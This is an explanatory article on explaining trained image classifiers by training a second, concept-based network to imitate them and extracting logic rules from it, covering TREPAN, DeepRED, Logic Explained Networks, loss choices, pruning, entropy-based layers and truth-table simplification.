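# Explaining a trained image classifier with a second network that approximates its decisions as logic rules

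## What does it mean to explain a classifier with a second network?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus", "beagle" or "valley". It takes the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue, so a square colour image 224 pixels wide is about 150,000 numbers. It then computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, on many labelled pictures until the network's labels are mostly correct.

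An image classifier outputs a label without giving a reason for it. A developer can print every weight in the network, but this explains very little. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, has 62 million parameters, according to Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to other units. Neural networks also hold information in distributed form, so a single number means almost nothing apart from its neighbours (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*), and a developer shouldn't expect to find one weight that stands for "wheels".

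One way to make a classifier's decisions understandable is to use only models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees. Another is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the trained classifier unchanged and adds a readable explanation. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list several post-hoc tools, including the surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. They also warn that post-hoc explanations can mislead. A neural network can serve as the surrogate if its behaviour can be written as logic rules.

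### The classifier, the concepts and the second network

The method has three parts. The classifier, g, is already trained and stays frozen. A set of concepts that a person can name, such as "has wheels" or "has yellow panels", describes each picture, with a score from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for each concept. The second network, f, takes only these scores as input and produces an answer for each class. Papers also call g the black box or the teacher, and f the explainer.

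Engineers train the second network, f, on the answers of the original classifier, g, rather than on the true labels. If c is the list of concept scores for a picture x, f(c) should be close to g(x). Once it is, they round the scores and answers to true or false, usually at 0.5, and write down which combinations of concepts lead f to accept a class. This notation comes from *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021), which defines f as a mapping from [0,1]<sup>k</sup> to [0,1]<sup>r</sup>, for k concepts and r output classes. The one strict requirement is that each of the k inputs must have a description that a person understands.

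*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, November 2026) explains single classes of a frozen vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. It uses the classifier's internal description of those patches to learn a small set of regions that recur from picture to picture. Six of these regions matter for the school bus class, and they look like roof signs and lights, rows of windows, yellow panels, wheels, dark glass, and the road under the bus. A second network receives only maps of where the regions lie and learns to reproduce the classifier's yes-or-no decision. The researchers then set that network aside and fit a scorecard to the classifier's decisions. Each region adds a whole number of points if it fills enough of the picture, and the scorecard labels the picture a school bus if the total reaches 5. One bus in their examples scores 14, while an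 ambulance, which the classifier rejects, scores 2 for its wheels. A heat map of the same two pictures would show which areas mattered, but not which features are enough for a school bus or how much of the picture they must fill.

### How to read a rule

Most of the literature writes its rules in logical symbols instead of points. The symbol ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR, ¬ means NOT, and the arrow → means "if … then". Here is an invented rule for the school bus:

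(wheels ∧ yellow panels) ∨ (roof sign ∧ window row ∧ ¬red paint) → school bus

Under this rule, a picture is a school bus if it has wheels and yellow panels, or if it has a roof sign, a row of windows and no red paint. Each concept, together with its NOT if it has one, is called a literal, and this rule has five. The rule is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means it is a set of alternatives joined by OR, each made of literals joined by AND. A picture has to satisfy at least one alternative completely, so wheels alone are not enough.

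The arrow in the invented rule runs one way, so every picture that meets the condition is a school bus, but some school buses might meet neither alternative. A double arrow, ↔, means that the class applies exactly when the condition does. Ciravegna and colleagues give the toy example "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf". Anyone who reads it will suspect that the wolf photographs in the training data had snowy woods behind them, and that the classifier learned to recognize the woods. Finding such problems is much of the reason for wanting rules.

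Some papers describe their rules as "first-order logic", which sounds more powerful than it usually is here. Propositional logic deals in whole statements, each true or false, and connects them with AND, OR and NOT. First-order logic adds variables, relations between objects, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists", so it can express "there is a wheel below a window". The class rules in Ciravegna and colleagues have a much plainer form:

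∀c: school bus(c) ↔ wheels(c) ∧ yellow panels(c)

The sign ∀ means "for every", and c is again the list of concept scores for one picture. Without "for every picture", the rule is propositional. This seems to be normal in rule extraction, since Zhang and colleagues single out one older method, Gyan, for going further than propositional rules. Rules with numerical thresholds are propositional too, because a statement such as "Yellow panels fill more than a twentieth of the picture" is itself true or false, and Ciatto and colleagues note that comparisons of this kind reduce to propositions. A propositional rule is easy to check on any given picture, but it cannot state how the parts fit together, so a photograph of loose wheels beside a stack of yellow panels would satisfy the rule above.

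### One picture, a whole class, and agreement with the classifier

A local explanation accounts for the label of one image. A global explanation describes how the classifier decides a whole class. Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the step from one to the other with photographs of people. For a picture of a face, the local rule might be "nose ∧ lips → human"; for a person seen from behind, "feet ∧ hair ∧ ears → human". Put OR between the two conditions and the result is the beginning of a global rule, already in DNF. There is also middle ground, as Zhang and colleagues stress, because a rule can hold for a group of similar inputs without holding everywhere. (LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, fits its surrogate only to variations on one input.)

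Whatever its scope, a rule of this kind is itself a small classifier: a person or a program can apply it to a new picture and get an answer. Fidelity is the share of images on which the rule's answer matches the classifier's, while accuracy is the share on which an answer matches the true label. The two measures differ because a faithful explanation has to repeat the classifier's mistakes. In tests by Tredowicz and colleagues, the classifier called 64 images beagles, but only 43 of them were annotated as beagles. A rule with perfect fidelity would accept all 64, including the 21 without that annotation.

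### From questioning a network to building one for rules

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before those networks became good at photographs. The best-known early program is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), designed to turn a trained network into a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a class. Ordinary tree-growing programs learn from a fixed set of examples and run short of them towards the bottom of the tree, where each question rests on the few examples that got that far. But a trained network will label as many new examples as anyone cares to invent. TREPAN exploits this. It relabels the training data with the network's answers, and at each branch it makes up further inputs that fit all the questions higher up, gets the network's label for them, and chooses the next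 question on the basis of at least 1,000 cases. It extends the tree first at the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the fraction of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on them. Its questions can take an "m-of-n" form. "At least 2 of a, ¬b and c", for instance, is a compact way of writing (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c).

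On four data sets, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 86 to 96 per cent of test cases, a measure called fidelity. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5 per cent of the time and the tree 81.8 per cent, with a fidelity of 94.1 per cent. C4.5, a standard program that grew its tree straight from the data, was right 71.0 per cent of the time. For promoters, a type of DNA sequence, the tree's accuracy (87.6 per cent) was higher than its fidelity (85.7 per cent), so on some cases the tree was right and the network wrong. Those cases are improvements for a doctor or a biologist, but errors for someone who wants to know what the network does. The tests were small in scale, with networks of at most one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), no more than 40 hidden units, and data with between 13 and 64 features.

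TREPAN does not use the network's internal units or weights, though other programs of the period did. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the terms the field still uses for these approaches. Pedagogical methods work only from inputs and outputs, decompositional methods read the internal units and weights, and eclectic methods mix the two. Reading the units quickly becomes difficult as the number of inputs grows, because a rule may require each yes-or-no input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. This allows 3<sup>n</sup> combinations for n inputs, or about 3.5 billion for twenty.

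In 2016 Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended the decompositional approach to networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED grows decision trees that describe the output by thresholds on the last hidden layer, then trees that describe each of those thresholds by the layer before, and so on back to the input. At the end it substitutes the rules into one another until only inputs remain. (*Bern2Edge*, a 2026 paper on rules for small devices, still cites TREPAN and DeepRED as examples of the two approaches.)

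One test of DeepRED used a network built by hand to compute parity (whether an odd number of its eight inputs is on). A tree learner that had only the network's answers never did better than guessing on unseen cases. DeepRED, which also had access to the hidden layers, reproduced the network perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible inputs. This result supports using a network's hidden layers to extract rules. However, the perfect rule set contained 128 rules of eight terms each, and no shorter set in that format would have been correct.

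Extracting rules from image networks proved even harder. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) searched for m-of-n rules to describe the hidden units of deep networks, but often found none in the internal layers that were both simple and accurate enough. According to *NEUROLOGIC (2025)*, decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks.

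Another approach was to change the network so that rules would be easier to extract. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz did this by retraining a deep network in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, but the extracted rules then no longer explain quite the same network. From 2020 on, Ciravegna and co-workers designed networks for rule extraction from the start, and their Logic Explained Networks of 2021 brought these designs into one family. Such a network can learn from an existing classifier's answers, much as TREPAN's tree did, without changing the classifier. Because it is small and works on named concepts, people may be able to read it.

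### Why pixels are the special difficulty

The heart-disease data that TREPAN worked on had 13 features, and a doctor knows what each of them means. Images have thousands of inputs, and the individual inputs have no names. Zilke and colleagues faced this problem with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. Their network only had to tell the digit 1 from all others, and its hidden layers had just ten and five units. DeepRED still succeeded in only 4 of 21 runs, while 7 ran out of memory and 10 hit the 24-hour limit. It could not process the network at all unless pixels that the network did not need were discarded first.

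Even with faster computers, the rules would be hard to understand. A successful run yields conditions such as "pixel 407 is brighter than 0.3 and pixel 412 is darker than 0.8", but pixel 407 can be ink in one image and paper in the next. If the digit shifts slightly to the left, the rule needs different pixels, although a person would say that nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues include this point in their definition of interpretability, which requires explanations in "understandable terms" from the field in question. For images, they list patches of the picture and visual concepts: colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes.

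An image's pixels don't include scores for these concepts, so the scores have to come from people who annotate pictures, from another trained model, or from patterns inside the classifier, as in *AtomEx*. f can build its rules only from the scores it receives. If the classifier relies on yellow panels but "yellow panels" is not on the list of concepts, the rule can't include it, however long f is trained.

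## How is the second network trained to imitate the classifier?

The second network can be trained on unlabeled pictures. Each picture x goes through the frozen classifier, which returns a score g<sub>i</sub>(x) for each class i, and through a separate model, which returns the picture's concept scores, c. For a photograph of a bus, c might be 0.9 for wheels, 0.8 for yellow panels and 0.1 for red paint, while the classifier's score for "school bus" might be 0.97. The second network, f, is trained to output 0.97 from the three concept scores.

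f starts with random weights, so its first answers are useless. A training program compares f<sub>i</sub>(c) with g<sub>i</sub>(x) on a batch of pictures and computes the loss, a number that grows as the two disagree. It then changes each weight of f slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the pictures again and again. (Each full pass is an epoch.) In the demonstration that Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, give for their software, the whole loop takes six lines of code and runs for 1,001 epochs on four examples. That demonstration learns from true labels. The same training serves for imitation once the targets change, as Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, explain.

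Adding training examples for the second network requires more pictures, though they can be unlabelled. TREPAN invented extra inputs, but that doesn't work here because an image classifier takes pixels and can't process an invented list of concept scores.

Because f receives only the concept scores, it must give the same answer for two pictures with identical scores, even when g classifies them differently. The only test of imitation in *Logic Explained Networks* avoids this problem because it used hospital records, and both networks took the same 90 features of each patient as input. In the experiments on pictures of digits and birds, Ciravegna and colleagues trained f on true labels. Those experiments show that the design can learn from concepts in images, but they don't show that it can imitate a separate image classifier.

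If the goal is to explain labels rather than scores, the target can be 1 for the winning class and 0 for all others. Rounding the scores at 0.5 can lose the label. With 200 classes, the highest score may be only 0.4, which is enough to make "school bus" the label but rounds to "false". Targets of 1 and 0 don't record how close the decision was.

### Why the targets include the classifier's mistakes

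The second network is trained on the classifier's answers, including the wrong ones, even if true labels are available. Training on true labels would teach it what distinguishes school buses from other things, which is not the same as how this classifier tells them apart.

Suppose the wolf classifier does rely on snow, as suspected. It then labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, and if f is trained on the classifier's answers, it can only match that label by using "snow". If f is trained on the true labels instead, the same photograph is evidence against using snow, and f will rely on ears and muzzles. The resulting rule would describe wolves more accurately, but it would hide the fault that the explanation was supposed to expose.

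*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) compared the two kinds of target, although on medical tables and without a second network. The researchers evolved sets of if-then rules, recombining and altering a population of 100 candidates over 200 generations. One version rewarded candidates for agreeing with a small neural network, the other for agreeing with the original labels. On cases from the middle of the data, where the network was trained, the rules that imitated the network were more accurate in seven of nine comparisons. On more extreme cases, they were more accurate in eight of nine. The margins were mostly small, such as 93.8 against 91.9 per cent on one breast cancer test and 71.2 against 70.8 per cent on one for diabetes. The researchers suspect that the network smooths out noise in the labels. The results are some evidence that a network's answers are good to learn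 from, but the study compared accuracy, not fidelity, so it doesn't show how much better the imitating rules describe the network.

In their last experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues replaced the patients with random values and had the network label them. Accuracy on the ordinary cases fell in all nine comparisons, in one of them from 93.8 to 88.3 per cent. They attributed this to the network's poor answers in regions where it had little training data. The rules had copied behaviour that hardly matters for real patients. An image explainer can go wrong in a similar way if its training images differ much from those the classifier handles in use.

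### What each loss lets the network get wrong

The usual loss for imitation is cross-entropy. For class i, summed over the training pictures, it is

L<sub>↔</sub> = −Σ [ g<sub>i</sub> log f<sub>i</sub> + (1 − g<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − f<sub>i</sub>) ].

(The version printed in *Logic Explained Networks* lacks the minus sign, so minimising it would push the second network's outputs away from the classifier's.) When the classifier fully accepts a picture, g<sub>i</sub> is 1 and only the first term remains, so the loss is −log f<sub>i</sub>. This is close to zero if f also accepts the picture, and it grows without limit as f<sub>i</sub> approaches 0. When the classifier rejects the picture, the second term grows in the same way as f<sub>i</sub> approaches 1. The loss therefore penalises misses and false alarms equally, and confident errors most. The trained network supports a two-way rule, "class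 ↔ condition".

Ciravegna and colleagues also give two losses that punish only one kind of error. Both are hinge losses, which stay at zero on one side of a point and rise in a straight line on the other:

L<sub>→</sub> = Σ max{0, g<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>}, for rules of the form "class → condition",

L<sub>←</sub> = Σ max{0, f<sub>i</sub> − g<sub>i</sub>}, for rules of the form "condition → class".

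Here is what each loss charges for a single picture, using natural logarithms:

| Classifier's score | Second network's score | L<sub>↔</sub> | L<sub>→</sub> | L<sub>←</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accepts) | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 (accepts) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 (rejects) | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 (rejects) | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.1 |

L<sub>→</sub> penalizes the second network for every school bus it misses, but not for accepting extra pictures. The resulting rule gives necessary conditions. For example, everything the classifier calls a school bus has wheels, but so do many other things. L<sub>←</sub> penalizes the network only for accepting pictures that the classifier does not, so the resulting rule gives sufficient conditions, as in the invented school bus rule with its one-way arrow.

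The difference shows in rules that Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, extracted for a classifier of objects and their parts. With a one-sided loss they obtained "bicycle → saddle ∨ handlebar". With a two-sided loss, the rule for the same class became

bicycle ↔ (chainwheel ∧ ¬cow ∧ handlebar) ∨ (chainwheel ∧ ¬cow ∧ saddle).

It has to keep out everything that isn't a bicycle, and so it is longer and stranger.

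The choice of loss matters most where the concepts are too coarse to separate the pictures the classifier accepts from those it rejects. Suppose ten pictures have identical concept scores, and the classifier accepts seven outright and rejects three. Cross-entropy is lowest if f outputs the average, 0.7, which rounds to "yes" and is wrong about three pictures. L<sub>→</sub> falls to zero only if f outputs 1, which includes all seven accepted pictures. L<sub>←</sub> falls to zero only if f outputs 0, which avoids the three false alarms but misses all seven accepted pictures. A safety engineer who needs to know what is enough to trigger a label would want L<sub>←</sub>, even though the rule may then cover few cases.

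A network can reach zero loss under a one-sided loss without imitating the classifier, by accepting everything under L<sub>→</sub> or rejecting everything under L<sub>←</sub>. Ciravegna and colleagues note that such losses need a further restriction, such as fixing the network's bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum). In their 2020 work, they addressed the problem by also training the explainer on whatever true labels they had. Their 2021 experiments with labels or a classifier's answers as targets all use cross-entropy, so most of the evidence for this family of networks concerns two-way rules.

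### Fewer connections, fewer concepts

A network can match the classifier perfectly and still produce a rule too long to be a useful explanation. Each alternative in the written rule mentions every concept that f depends on, either plainly or with a NOT. For birds, Ciravegna and colleagues use 108 attributes, such as the shape of the bill and the colour of the crown, so a single alternative could contain 108 literals. If f depends on only five attributes, each alternative has at most five literals and there are at most 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 alternatives.

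The pressure towards fewer concepts starts during training, with an addition to the loss:

total loss = imitation loss + λ Σ |w|,

where the sum runs over the weights w that the designer wants to keep small. This is the L1 penalty. It pulls on every weight with the same force, however small the weight already is, so a connection that contributes little to the imitation ends up at or near zero. (A penalty on squared weights pulls less and less as a weight shrinks, and tends to leave many small weights behind.) The constant λ sets how much disagreement with the classifier the designer will accept for a simpler network.

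Pruning then permanently removes the weak connections. Ciravegna and colleagues use three network designs, each built around a different pruning method.

Each unit in the **ψ (psi) network** may keep only a fixed number of incoming connections, with suggested values between 2 and 9. The program cuts the connections with the smallest weights. In the 2020 version, Ciravegna and colleagues removed one connection per unit at a time until each unit had two, retraining briefly after each cut so that the remaining weights could adjust. An output can then depend on at most four concepts if there is one hidden layer, and at most eight if there are two.

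All units in a ψ network are sigmoids, which output values between 0 and 1. A program can therefore round every hidden unit to true or false, write it as a small formula, and substitute the formulas into one another, much as DeepRED did. Every part of the network is readable, but with so few connections it learns poorly. Rounding also introduces errors. A hidden unit at 0.55 becomes "true" in the formula, although the next layer learned to work with 0.55. Ciravegna and colleagues point out in their 2023 overview that such errors add up from layer to layer.

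The **μ (mu) network** limits only which concepts it takes as inputs. The program calculates each concept's strength as the square root of the sum of the squared weights leading from it into the first hidden layer. It then divides each strength by the largest one and removes any concept whose ratio is below 0.5. If wheels, yellow panels and red paint have strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4, the ratios are 1, 0.75 and 0.2, so red paint is removed. The program does this halfway through training so that the network can adapt to having fewer inputs during the second half.

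After that input stage, the μ network is an ordinary network, and the designer can choose any number of connections and any type of unit. It learns almost as well as an unrestricted network, but its hidden units can't be interpreted, so a person can check which concepts go in and which answers come out but not the steps in between. It also uses the same set of concepts for every class. This works badly for a problem with 200 bird species, because the bill may identify one species and the wing another. Training a separate small μ network for each class solves this problem.

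The **ReLU network** keeps all its connections and prunes only on paper, for one picture at a time. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on its weighted sum if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any given picture some units are therefore silent, and the rest just multiply and add. Multiplying and adding in several layers comes to the same thing as doing it once, so for that picture the entire network reduces to

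f(c) = σ(Ŵc + b̂),

where σ is the sigmoid, Ŵ holds one weight per concept and b̂ is a constant. The program can now drop the concepts with small weights in Ŵ, and the network itself remains unchanged.

An invented network with two hidden units shows how this works and what can go wrong:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 2·wheels + yellow panels − 1)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 3·red paint − 1)

f = σ(2h<sub>1</sub> − 4h<sub>2</sub> − 1)

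For a plain school bus, wheels and yellow panels are 1, red paint is 0, and the second unit is inactive. The network reduces to σ(4·wheels + 2·yellow panels − 3), which is σ(3), or 0.95. Red paint doesn't appear in this formula, so the explanation for this picture is "wheels ∧ yellow panels". A vehicle with wheels, yellow panels and red paint also satisfies this explanation, but it activates the second unit, and f rejects it with a score of σ(−5), less than 0.01.

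The ReLU network learns best of the three designs because pruning doesn't impair its learning. But Ciravegna and colleagues see its explanations as a weakness, because one drawn from a single picture may not hold for the class, and explanations for pictures of the same class can differ a good deal. They rate the μ network's explanations highest and consider that network the most attractive compromise overall.

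### A layer in which the concepts compete

The μ network uses a single set of concepts for all classes, which is an awkward restriction. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) removes it with a different first layer. Each class has its own copy of the layer, with separate weights, and within each copy, giving one concept more influence leaves less for the others.

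The layer first measures how much a class relies on concept j by adding up the sizes of all weights that leave it:

γ<sub>j</sub> = Σ |W<sub>j</sub>|.

It then turns these totals into shares that add up to 1, with a function known as softmax:

α<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>γ<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>l</sub> e<sup>γ<sub>l</sub>/τ</sup>.

Because the shares have a fixed total, one concept can gain only if others lose. Finally, the layer divides every share by the largest one and multiplies each concept score by the result:

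α̃<sub>j</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> / max<sub>u</sub> α<sub>u</sub>, and c̃<sub>j</sub> = α̃<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub>.

The strongest concept enters the network unchanged, and a concept with a multiplier near zero contributes almost nothing. The network then computes its usual weighted sums, using c̃ in place of c. The written rule includes only concepts whose multiplier is at least 0.5.

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the concepts compete. Dividing a concept's share by the largest share gives α̃<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>−d/τ</sup>, where d is the distance between γ<sub>j</sub> and the largest γ. A concept therefore stays in the rule if d is no more than τ log 2, or about 0.69τ. For example, if the totals are 3 for yellow panels, 2 for wheels and 1 for red paint, the distances are 0, 1 and 2. At a temperature of 0.7, which Barbiero and colleagues use for birds, the limit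 is 0.49 and only yellow panels stay in the rule. At 5, their setting for handwritten digits, the limit is 3.5 and all three concepts stay.

Temperature alone doesn't make the network choose, since training could still settle on nearly equal totals. So the loss includes the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H(α) = −Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> log α<sub>j</sub>.

Entropy is zero when one concept has the entire share and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k concepts are equal. The complete loss, written here for imitation, is

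L = L<sub>↔</sub>(g, f) + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> H(α<sup>i</sup>),

with one entropy term for each class i. Barbiero and colleagues put true labels where g stands, and their λ ranges from 10<sup>−7</sup> for digits to 10<sup>−3</sup> for hospital patients.

The researchers compared the entropy penalty with the L1 penalty on a toy problem with four yes-or-no inputs. One target was true when exactly one of the first two inputs was true, so the other two were irrelevant. With the new layer and an L1 penalty, the third input still had a multiplier of about 0.99 after 18,000 epochs. The entropy penalty led the layer to discard the inputs it did not need. This was a single small test. Both penalties had the same coefficient of 10<sup>−4</sup> even though weights and entropies are on different scales, so a stronger L1 penalty might have done better.

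The settings also controlled rule length less predictably than the formulas suggest. Barbiero and colleagues tried twelve combinations of temperature and λ on data about whether countries are electoral democracies. The network's accuracy stayed between 94.1 and 94.9 per cent, and the average rule length varied between 1.6 and 3.3 terms with no steady pattern. At a temperature of 4, raising λ from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> lengthened the rules from 1.7 to 3.1 terms, and raising it again to 10<sup>−3</sup> shortened them to 2.0. Because these differences are small and results vary between runs, an engineer would have to try several settings and compare the rules.

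Unlike the ψ and μ designs, the entropy-based layer does not remove any connections. A concept with a multiplier of 0.24 is left out of the written rule but still reaches the network at about a quarter of its strength. The rule can therefore differ from f, which may itself differ from the classifier.

Some later designs build logic into the network, which reduces the need to prune an ordinary one. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for tabular data whose units compute AND and OR, with NOT added. *LogicCBMs* (2025) describes an image classifier with a layer of logic gates, each of which takes a pair of concepts. Both networks learn from labels. They could in principle be trained on another classifier's answers instead, but that would be a new experiment.

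### Training the classifier and the explainer together

The description so far assumes that the classifier is already trained and no longer changes. Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) instead train both networks together. Their classifier recognises parts as well as objects, so the explainer can use the classifier's outputs as concepts and describe "horse" by "hoof", "ear" and "neck". The program first sets the "horse" output to zero, because the explainer would otherwise learn to predict "horse" from that output.

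For two-way rules, the loss that links the two networks is Σ |g<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>|, the sum of L<sub>→</sub> and L<sub>←</sub>. Unlike in ordinary imitation, training can reduce this loss by changing either network. It can bring f closer to the classifier, or it can change the classifier so that f can match it more easily.

The researchers first trained the classifier alone for 25 epochs, because they were concerned that the extra losses might otherwise dominate. In each of the four rounds that followed, they trained the explainer for 10 epochs. From the second round on, they also trained the classifier for another 25 epochs per round, bringing its total to 100. They compared the result with a classifier trained normally for 100 epochs.

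Joint training changed the classifiers and made them slightly better. On pictures of objects and parts, with ten labelled examples per class, normal training reached an F1 score of 57.0 per cent. F1 combines the share of a class's pictures that the classifier identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. Joint training reached 58.5 with the one-sided loss L<sub>→</sub> and 57.1 with the two-sided loss. On celebrity portraits with 25 labelled examples per class, the score rose from 54.7 to 56.1 with L<sub>→</sub>. With 100 examples per class, the gains were smaller, at most 0.4 points for objects and 0.9 for faces. The explainer seems to help by enforcing consistency on the unlabelled pictures, which matters most when labels are scarce.

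This side effect is welcome to someone still building a classifier, but it defeats the purpose for someone who has to explain one already in use, as with the retraining that González and co-workers tried. The rules describe the jointly trained classifier, and a gain of one point in the average score doesn't show how many individual pictures have changed their label. Joint training also makes the loss harder to interpret, because disagreement between the two networks can disappear when the classifier changes. With a frozen classifier, any disagreement that remains after training is a failure of the explainer or its concepts, and it stays visible.

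## How does the trained second network become a written rule?

After training, f matches the classifier's decisions on most pictures, but it is still a set of weights. To turn it into a rule, a program runs f on many pictures and builds a truth table, which lists combinations of true and false inputs next to the output for each. The program rounds every concept score and every output of f to 1 (true) if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 (false) if it is lower. Suppose a picture scores 0.9 for wheels, 0.8 for yellow panels and 0.2 for a row of windows, and f outputs 0.95 for "school bus". Its row has 1, 1, 0 for the concepts and 1 for the output. The table has no columns for concepts that f discarded during training.

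A textbook truth table has one row for every possible combination of concepts, so three concepts need 8 rows and twenty need over a million. Here the table contains only the combinations that occur in the pictures, and some rows repeat. Barbiero and colleagues therefore call it an "empirical" truth table. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) use the same procedure.

### From one row to a rule for the class

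A local explanation needs only one row. The program writes each true concept as it stands, puts NOT before each false one, and joins them with AND. The picture above gives

wheels ∧ yellow panels ∧ ¬window row → school bus.

Every picture with the same row gets the same explanation. To explain the whole class, the program takes all the rows that f accepts and joins their conditions with OR, so the result is already in DNF.

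A varied class can produce dozens of alternatives, some of which come from only one or two odd pictures. Barbiero and colleagues rank the alternatives by support, the number of pictures each one covers, and add them to the class rule in that order as long as this improves the rule's accuracy on a separate set of validation pictures. They measure accuracy against the true labels, but an engineer explaining a frozen classifier should measure it against the classifier's predictions, as in training.

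The finished rule usually has a double arrow, "class ↔ condition". It is exact at best for the combinations in the table, and not even for those if the program drops a row that f accepts.

### An example with 1,000 pictures

In this invented example there are three concepts, and only five combinations of them occur:

| Wheels | Yellow panels | Window row | Pictures | Classifier's "school bus" answers | Second network |
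|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 90 | accepts |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 15 | accepts |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 110 | 5 | rejects |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 0 | rejects |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | rejects |

The second network accepts pictures with wheels and yellow panels but no windows because the classifier accepts 15 of those 20. It rejects pictures with wheels and windows but no yellow panels, since the classifier accepts only 5 of 110. Joining the two accepted rows gives

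(wheels ∧ yellow panels ∧ window row) ∨ (wheels ∧ yellow panels ∧ ¬window row) → school bus.

The alternatives differ only in whether there is a row of windows. Once a picture has wheels and yellow panels, windows make no difference, and the rule shrinks from six literals to two:

wheels ∧ yellow panels → school bus.

If the program drops the rarer row, with its 20 pictures, it has nothing to merge, and the rule stays at "wheels ∧ yellow panels ∧ window row". This rule is stricter and longer than the merged one, even though it comes from fewer rows. Keeping the row makes the rule agree with the classifier on 15 of the 20 pictures instead of 5, so a validation check on similar pictures would keep it. A fixed minimum of, say, 50 pictures per row would remove it.

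### Simplifying longer rules

With more rows, programs usually find such mergers with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, from the 1950s. It merges any two accepted rows that differ in exactly one concept and leaves that concept blank. It repeats this on the merged rows until no more can be merged, then picks a smallest set of the remaining conditions that still covers every accepted row. Simplifying the rule this way doesn't reduce fidelity, because the short rule gives the same answer as the long one on every combination of concepts. One package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, has one command that joins the local explanations with OR and another that simplifies the result.

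The length of the rules depends on the data. For the pied-billed grebe, Barbiero and colleagues obtained a rule with two literals, a brown under-tail and a size of 9 to 16 inches. The rule for the least flycatcher had ten, eight of them with a NOT. In their test on even and odd digits, the concepts were the ten digits, and the rule for "even" had 50 literals. Each of its five alternatives requires one even digit and excludes the other nine.

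Quine–McCluskey can't shorten that rule because no two rows differ in just one concept. Going from a 2 to a 4, for example, switches one concept off and another on. A person would write "zero ∨ two ∨ four ∨ six ∨ eight", but this is not logically equivalent, because it also accepts something that is both a 2 and a 3. The short version works only for a reader who knows that a digit can't have two values at once.

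Benamira, Guérand and colleagues found a way to supply such knowledge in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (2023). They build networks for tabular data from small blocks with at most nine yes-or-no inputs, so a program can try every combination, at most 512 per block, whether or not it appears in the data. If a combination is impossible, the researchers enter "don't care" in the table, and the Quine–McCluskey algorithm uses whichever answer makes the rule shorter. For example, one of their rules required a person to be born in the UK and not born in the US, and the don't-care entries removed the condition about the US.

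### Combinations that no picture shows

In the school bus example, three of the eight possible combinations never occur: yellow panels alone, windows alone, and yellow panels with windows but no wheels. Every picture with yellow panels also has wheels, so "wheels ∧ yellow panels" and "yellow panels" give the same answer on all 1,000 pictures. Since each missing combination could be accepted or rejected, 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 logical functions fit the table equally well.

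The extraction procedure writes down only accepted rows, so by default it rejects every combination that is missing. This default is the only reason "wheels" appears in the rule. If the program marked the missing combinations as "don't care" instead, Quine–McCluskey would return "yellow panels". Some missing combinations are impossible, such as being born in two countries, but others can occur, as when a photograph shows the side of a bus and cuts off the wheels. The digit test has the same ambiguity. Ciravegna and colleagues report two rules for "even" that agree on all ten digits but differ on combinations outside the data.

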